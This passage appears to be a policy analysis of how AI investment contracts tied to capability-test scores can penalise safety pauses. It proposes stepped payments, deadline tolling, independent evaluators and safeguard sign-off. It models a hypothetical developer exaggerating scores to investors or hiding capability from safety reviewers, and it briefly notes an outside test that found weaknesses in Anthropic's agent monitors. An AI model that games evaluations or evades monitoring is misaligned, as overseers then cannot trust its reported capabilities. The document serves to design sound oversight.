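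A 1986 American tax law allows a cleaner comparison. It made some companies switch their tax accounting from counting cash when they received it to the accrual method, which counts income when it is earned. They already used the accrual method in their reports to investors, so their taxable income and reported profits moved closer together. Guenther, Maydew and Nutter found that these companies began to postpone income in their public accounts, apparently to delay the tax on it. Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin later found that the companies' reported profits became less informative to investors than those of companies that had used the accrual method for tax all along.

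From 1987 to 1989, the same law taxed part of the gap between the figures. An affected company could owe about ten cents more in tax for each extra dollar of profit it reported to investors. Several early studies found that these companies reported lower profits, but Choi, Gramlich and Thomas later questioned the studies' methods.

The drawbacks of using a single figure are less disputed. Atwood, Drake and Myers found in 2010 that where the profit reported to investors was closer to taxable profit, this year's profit predicted next year's profit and future cash flow less well. This makes sense because tax rules exist to raise revenue and encourage certain spending, so a company that follows them in its public accounts gives investors figures suited to the tax authority.

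A single AI test would probably have the same problem, since an investor and a safety reviewer may need scores that differ as much as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3. A single score might make it harder for Calder to mislead either of them, but at least one of them wouldn't get the information they need.

Since 2004, American tax law has required companies with at least $10 million in assets to file a form, Schedule M-3, that explains line by line why the profit in their accounts differs from their taxable profit. The two figures can serve different purposes, and the tax authority can see where they differ. Calder could likewise keep two tests if it had to explain to both its investor and the safety reviewer why a model scored 82 on one and 76 on the other.

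### Who gained and who decided

| Case | Did the money favour triggering the rule? | Who decided | How independent was the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine contracts | Yes, for the manufacturers | WHO's director-general | No known stake, but some advisers had industry ties |
| Southwest discount | No, because Boeing would have to pay | The FAA | No stake in the discount, but heavy reliance on Boeing |
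| Bank bonds, capital ratio | Yes for shareholders in a write-off, no in a conversion | The bank, with outside checks | Not independent |
| Bank bonds, viability event | Yes, for UBS and the rescue | FINMA | No stake in the bonds, but a strong interest in the rescue |
| One profit figure | Investors reward a high figure and tax penalises it | The company, with outside checks | Not independent |

The FAA and WHO were about equally independent formally, since neither would receive any of the money, but their evidence came from different sources. Health agencies and laboratories in dozens of countries were counting flu cases, so a vaccine manufacturer could not have hidden the outbreak or invented one. The FAA learned about MCAS mainly from Boeing, which could have lost up to $400 million with one customer by explaining the software fully. An outside body that used only Calder's results to decide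 whether Calder had reached 80 would be in the FAA's position, however carefully the contract protected its independence.

Calder's $5 billion is most like the vaccine contracts in that the money arrives when the safety rule takes effect. But the comparison understates the risk in Calder's case, because Calder can bring the hazard forward itself. GlaxoSmithKline could not make the virus spread, so it could at most have lobbied for an earlier announcement. These cases are therefore better evidence of how money distorts a determination than of how it speeds up a hazard. The drug industry's bonuses for advancing weak candidates are a closer guide to the second problem.

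## Writing contract terms that do not penalise caution

Boeing, Britain's health officials and Credit Suisse all agreed their terms before anyone knew how events would turn out. Calder and its investor can still choose theirs, and they should start with the trigger, because a different one may make some of the other protections unnecessary.

### Choosing a trigger other than ability

The investor could tie payments to fixed dates, chip deliveries, revenue, or safety work such as meeting a security standard. Companies can drop a capability trigger even after relying on one for years, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2026. Fixed dates give Calder no contractual reason to hurry. But they also prevent the investor from stopping payments if the project fails, so the investor will want more shares for its money or a right to cancel. A right to cancel whenever a model disappoints the investor would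 act as an unwritten capability milestone.

Computing and revenue targets depend less directly on a model's ability, but they still depend on it, since more chips allow a stronger model and a model held back for safety earns nothing. Some terms used in takeovers of drug companies would make a revenue target easier to meet. Gibson Dunn's sample clauses for sellers count sales over a rolling period instead of a single calendar year. If a law forces down a drug's price, the clauses count the affected sales at an agreed reference price.

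The same device could cover a safety delay. In the earlier example, Calder missed its revenue target by $1 billion because it had held back a model that would have earned $2 billion. Calder would keep the investment if the contract credited it with those sales. The parties would have to agree on the credit in advance, when they know little about the model and Calder has an incentive to name a high figure. Payers also resist such terms. In all three recent drug deals with sales milestones that Gibson Dunn examined, the contract subtracted government rebates from sales, so the former shareholders bore the risk of a price cut.

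### Paying only when someone has accepted the safeguards

If the payment must be triggered by ability, the investor can hold the money until a reviewer accepts the safeguards that Calder's framework requires at that level. Moving engineers from security to training would then delay the payment. If Calder scored 80 on 20 December but had no safeguards until February, it would wait until February for its money.

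This puts the reviewer under great pressure, because one signature releases $5 billion. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that even when a company gives control to people with no financial stake, they may give in to investors if the company would otherwise fail. A written checklist agreed at signing would help the reviewer resist. It would also help to set a later deadline for the safeguards than for the score, so that nobody has to sign on New Year's Eve.

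The reviewer also needs to see the safeguards working. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as a developer's own staff. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An outsider can therefore test a safeguard instead of reading a description of it. But the trial was one person testing some of one developer's monitoring systems, and a reviewer would have to check far more to sign off on everything a framework requires.

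Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators' findings to serve as evidence rather than the final word, with regulators, courts or insurers deciding what follows. Calder could do this by having the evaluator report on each checklist item and a separate reviewer, such as a trust, make the determination. The law does little yet to help Calder find an evaluator or a reviewer. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn a state designation, but it doesn't require developers to use them, and Illinois won't require annual outside audits of large developers until 2028.

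Another weakness of the condition is that Calder and its investor can change their contract whenever both agree, and in late December both might prefer to drop the safeguards. The reviewer should therefore be a party to this part of the contract, with a right to refuse changes to it. The contract should also refer to the framework as it stood at signing, or to a later version only if it is stricter. Otherwise Calder's board could remove the condition by amending the framework.

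### Stopping the clock for a safety delay

Tolling extends a contract's deadline by the time lost to a stated cause. Gibson Dunn's clause for sellers tolls deadlines for delays outside the company's reasonable control, such as a government shutdown, while its clause for buyers allows no extension for regulatory delay. Neither clause would help Calder, because its pause is its own decision. Its contract has to list safety pauses as a cause for tolling, including pauses that its framework permits but does not require. Otherwise, a voluntary delay like Anthropic's in November 2026 would not count.

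The investor will worry that Calder could call any delay a safety delay. To prevent this, the contract can require the head of safety to record the reason when the pause begins, and the reviewer to confirm it soon afterwards. Calder should also have to stop all work meant to raise the score during the pause. Otherwise it could pause training but raise the score by improving the software around the model while the deadline was suspended.

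Limiting the length of an extension protects the investor, which has to keep the money available until it ends. If the investor loses 6% a year in returns by doing so, extending a $5 billion commitment by 180 days costs it about $150 million. A 180-day limit would have covered OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and the six weeks Anthropic announced, but the contract would still penalise longer pauses, perhaps including one to build security that could resist a leading state.

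When the payer controls the model, as under a contingent value right, the extension should have no limit. With a 180-day limit, an owner could avoid the payment by pausing for 181 days.

Moving the deadline leaves open whether Calder broke a promise to try hard enough, so the contract should list a safety pause among the decisions that are not a breach. Gibson Dunn calls an express list of permitted decisions the most valuable clause a buyer can obtain. It would be just as useful to a developer that has promised a certain level of effort.

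### Replacing the cliff with steps

Instead of paying $5 billion at 80, the investor could pay $0.25 billion for each point from 70 to 90, which adds up to the same maximum. With separate tests for the investor and the safety reviewer, exaggerating the investor's score by d points would then bring Calder:

gain = 0.25d − 0.1d² (in billions of dollars)

Each extra point of exaggeration earns $0.25 billion, while its cost rises at a rate of 0.2d. Calder does best where the two are equal:

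0.2d = 0.25, so d = 1.25 points

Under the cliff payment, Calder could profit from exaggerating by up to 7.1 points. With stepped payments, the most profitable exaggeration is 1.25 points, which earns Calder about $156 million.

Replacing the cliff with steps may not reduce the average exaggeration. If Calder's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90, the average is about 1.25 points under either scheme. The cliff produces large exaggerations in about a third of cases, and the steps produce a small one in almost every case. The investor still does much better with steps, because it overpays by about $0.3 billion each time instead of sometimes overpaying by $5 billion.

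An investor that has no use for a model scoring 72 may want a narrower range. If the same $5 billion is spread over scores from 76 to 84, each point is worth $0.625 billion and the best exaggeration rises to 3.1 points.

Steps cause a new problem when the same test also determines which safeguards are required. At a score of 80, Calder must spend $1.5 billion on safeguards, but the next point earns it only $0.25 billion. If its model's true score is 82, reporting just under 80 saves Calder the $1.5 billion, loses it $0.5 billion of the payment and costs $0.4 billion to arrange. Calder would hide its model's ability for any true score from 80 to about 82.6. The investor can remove this incentive by paying a separate $1.5 billion once the reviewer accepts the safeguards.

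Drug companies already use payments that rise with sales. Cleary Gottlieb's *Contingent Value Rights in Pharma Deals* (2021) gives the example of 2.5% of sales in one range and 5% in a higher one. Most contracts in Gibson Dunn's survey also pay for each milestone separately instead of requiring all of them to be met. But sales are easier to audit than a model's ability, and no AI developer appears to have published a contract that ties payment to each point on a capability test.

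### Using one measurement or sharing two

The simplest way to guard against conflicting reports is to use a single measurement. If the investor and the safety reviewer need different tests, the contract can require Calder to show both of them every result. How much that would reveal depends on the size of the tests.

Suppose each test has 200 questions and a model's true score is 80 on both. Chance alone could separate its two results by almost 8 points, so neither reviewer could object to a smaller gap with much confidence. If Calder reported 82 to its investor and just under 80 to the safety reviewer, the difference would escape notice. Even with 2,000 questions on each test, chance could produce a gap of about 2.5 points, which is still larger than Calder's. Scores on tests of different abilities would honestly differ by more than this. Disclosure therefore makes crude manipulation detectable,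 but it doesn't help when a model is slightly over the threshold, which is the case that matters most.

A stronger term uses the higher result for safety, so that an 80 on either test triggers the safeguards. Calder then can't collect the payment for an 80 without taking on the safeguards too. But this term produces more false alarms. If a model's true score is 78, the chance of a false 80 rises from about one in four with a single test to about 44% with two. Calder would sometimes pay for safeguards a little before it needed them.

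### Fixing the test and its successor

The contract should include a schedule that fixes the version of the model, the software around it, the computing power allowed for each question, the number of attempts and the marking rules. Kalkar and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator examined.

Precise wording helps only if the parties have chosen the right event. Shire bought the drug company SARcode in 2013 for $160 million upfront. The former shareholders' representative later sued for $425 million, arguing that the approval of SARcode's drug had triggered further payments. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the milestone depended on particular trial endpoints.

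A precise trigger also goes out of date. Under Gibson Dunn's clause for sellers, approval by a successor route counts if the result is substantially similar and the route is not materially harder. When a test changes, the parties can be more exact by running older models on both versions. Suppose three models scored 60, 70 and 78 on the old test and 35, 48 and 58 on the new one. A straight line fitted to those results converts a score of 80 on the old test to about 61 on the new one. None of the three models reached 80 on the old test, so the parties should expect some error in this estimate.

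They should also agree in advance what will trigger the switch, such as rivals' models scoring above 90. Without such a rule, the investor may decide that the test is outdated just as Calder is about to pass it. The safeguards should stay in force whatever happens to the test.

### Separating the decision from the money

The best evidence for any of these terms comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, and 29% of the audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit.

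For half the plants, the researchers changed the system:

- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- They had a second team repeat some readings without warning. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution, with the dirtiest plants cutting the most. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. A factory's emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI model's ability. Still, Calder's investor could pay a second team to rerun a random fifth of the test.

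Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Developers would pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator would assign the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The proposal is a response to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could go to another agency if the first refused it a top rating.

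No such fund exists for AI, but two companies can imitate part of it by paying a fixed fee into a trust at signing and letting the trustee choose the evaluator. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to support its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board still relies on Meta for more money, so Calder and its investor should pay the whole fee at the start. SecureBio, which assesses AI models, already protects itself by refusing any funding that depends on its results.

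Article 92 of the EU's directive on bank supervision, *Remuneration policies*, requires banks to pay control staff, who check on their colleagues, for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". It also requires a remuneration committee or the bank's management body to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers.

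Calder would need a stricter version of the bank rule. That rule concerns particular business areas, so a risk officer can still own shares in the bank. In a large bank, one trading desk may hardly affect the share price. Calder has one main business, so its safety testers should hold no shares. If 20 people run the decisive tests and each would normally receive $600,000 a year in shares, paying them cash instead would cost $12 million a year.

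Executives need a different arrangement, because they will usually own shares regardless of the contract's terms. Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out its expectations for delaying bonuses and taking them back in *Remuneration* (2025). Calder could likewise delay any milestone bonus for several years and take it back if the score proved false. These banking rules are a precedent for such terms, but they don't show that the terms work.

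### Telling people about the trigger

Calder's head of safety can't object to a clause they haven't seen. The board also needs to know about the clause before it amends the framework or hears a warning about the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Members of that body will better understand the pressure behind a disagreement if they know that $5 billion depends on the outcome.

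The public should at least know what kind of event releases the money. American securities rules let companies black out some contract terms but don't require them to. Calder could disclose that payment depends on a test of programming ability and keep the score secret, as Anthropic did with Google's revenue targets. Rivals would then learn something about Calder's plans. If Calder were a listed company, staff who knew that the payment was close might also have to stop trading its shares until the company made an announcement.

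### Redrafting a bad clause

Calder's original clause might read, in plain language: "The investor will pay Calder $5 billion if Calder certifies by 31 December that any of its models has scored at least 80 on the agreed test." Calder certifies its own success, with whichever model and software it likes, and loses everything if it is a day late. A replacement could read:

1. The investor will pay $175 million for each point that the named model scores above 70, up to 90, and a proportionate amount for part of a point.
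2. The investor will pay another $1.5 billion when the reviewer accepts the safeguards that Calder's framework requires at 80. Until then, it will hold back the money for points above 80.
3. Calder will put those safeguards in place if either the investor's test or the safety test shows 80 or more. The framework is today's version, or a later one if it is stricter.
4. Calder must complete the investor's test by 31 December. A safety pause moves that date back by the time lost, up to 180 days in total, if the head of safety records the reason at the start, the reviewer confirms it and Calder stops all work meant to raise the score. Such a pause is not a breach.
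5. The trustee will choose an evaluator to run the test once, under the attached conditions, for a fixed fee that both sides have paid in advance.
6. Nobody who runs the test or accepts the safeguards may hold shares in Calder or the investor. The two companies may change these terms only with the reviewer's consent, and will publish the kind of event that releases the money.

The investor can still pay at most $5 billion. The next table compares Calder's best choices under the original clause, with a separate safety test, and under the replacement. The gains are net of what Calder spends on any safeguards and on shifting its scores.

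| True score | Original: what Calder does | Original: gain | Replacement: what Calder does | Replacement: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Reports 80 to the investor | $1.4 billion | Reports 74.9 | $0.8 billion |
| 78 | Reports 80 to the investor | $4.6 billion | Reports 78.9 | $1.5 billion |
| 82 | Hides 2 points from the safety reviewer and skips the safeguards | $4.6 billion | Reports 82.9 and builds the safeguards | $2.2 billion |
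| 84 | Reports honestly and builds the safeguards | $3.5 billion | Reports 84.9 and builds the safeguards | $2.5 billion |

The model that scores 82 now gets its safeguards, because the investor refunds their cost and Calder gains nothing by avoiding them. Calder still exaggerates the score by almost a point, for a profit of about $77 million.

Most of the large sum Calder appears to lose comes from payments it could previously get by cheating or from safeguards it could skip. Suppose Calder reports honestly, and its December score averages 80 and is equally likely to fall above or below that. The original clause costs the investor $2.5 billion on average. The replacement also costs the investor $2.5 billion, with $1.75 billion for points and $0.75 billion for safeguards.

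The replacement clause also reduces the cost of a pause. In the earlier example, a six-week pause lost Calder the whole $5 billion. The same pause would now move the deadline to 11 February, a week after the model scored 80, so Calder would collect $3.25 billion and lose about $37 million in interest. Some pressure to hurry remains, because Calder could still gain by moving 100 engineers from security to training. That move was worth $500 million under the original clause. If it adds one point to the expected score, it is now worth $175 million, less whatever Calder loses because the safeguards are late.

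The weakest part of the replacement is the $1.5 billion refund, because nobody knows at signing what the safeguards will cost. If they cost $2.5 billion, Calder would again gain by hiding ability, by up to about 1.8 points, even though it would have to lower both scores. Refunding the actual cost would avoid this but would give Calder little reason to control its spending.

### What investors may object to

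No investor appears to have commented publicly on terms like these. The closest guide to what investors would probably want is what buyers ask for in drug deals. Gibson Dunn's opening draft for buyers has a fixed deadline, no partial credit and no payment unless the company meets every milestone. An investor would have good reasons to want the same from Calder. Under the replacement clause, the investor pays $875 million for a model that scores 75, which may be of no use to it. The investor also has to keep its money ready for up to six more months and depends on a reviewer it can't dismiss.

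Weiss objects more broadly that unusual safety-minded structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible development needs. He is writing about control rights and limits on profit, which restrict an investor far more than a movable deadline does. His doubts about profit limits are more relevant to the simplest remedy, a smaller milestone payment. Large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to a technology or new customers for their other products. Calder's investor could cut the milestone payment to $1 billion and offer cheap computing power in return for the same result, and a reviewer who read only the investment contract would think the problem had shrunk.

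Bargaining power will probably decide much of whether a developer gets these terms. In Gibson Dunn's survey, drug companies that obtained the most protective common promise, under which the buyer must ignore the cost of the milestone when deciding how hard to try to reach it, sold at a median of 86% above their earlier share price, compared with 41% for those that accepted standards favouring the buyer. The pattern is loose, and companies with no such promise at all were in between, at 68%, but it suggests that a developer with several eager investors should ask for these terms before it needs the money.

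### Which terms anyone has tried

Only the package of assigned auditors, central pay and repeat checks has support from a randomised experiment, and that was in another industry. The case for the other terms rests on reasoning. Companies already use rolling sales targets, sliding payments, deadlines suspended for outside delays and fixed fees for evaluators, but no study cited here isolates their effect on safety. No public contract seems to withhold an AI developer's money until someone accepts its safeguards, suspend a deadline during a voluntary safety pause, or let the higher of two scores decide the safety duty. A drafter who can get only a few of these terms should probably start with the movable deadline, because it removes the largest penalty for caution and costs the investor little unless Calder pauses.

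### Warning signs for a reviewer

- The whole payment depends on one date, and a safety pause doesn't move it.
- A pause counts as a breach or a default, or raises the interest on a loan.
- The contract accepts a score from any model, with any software and any number of attempts.
- The person who certifies the score, or accepts the safeguards, owns shares or will receive a bonus.
- The company and its investor can drop the safeguards condition without anyone else's consent.
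- The company loosened a safety threshold, or changed a safety test, in the months before the payment fell due.
- The head of safety has never seen the clause.
- The same investor also sells the developer chips or cloud services, and nobody has read those contracts.
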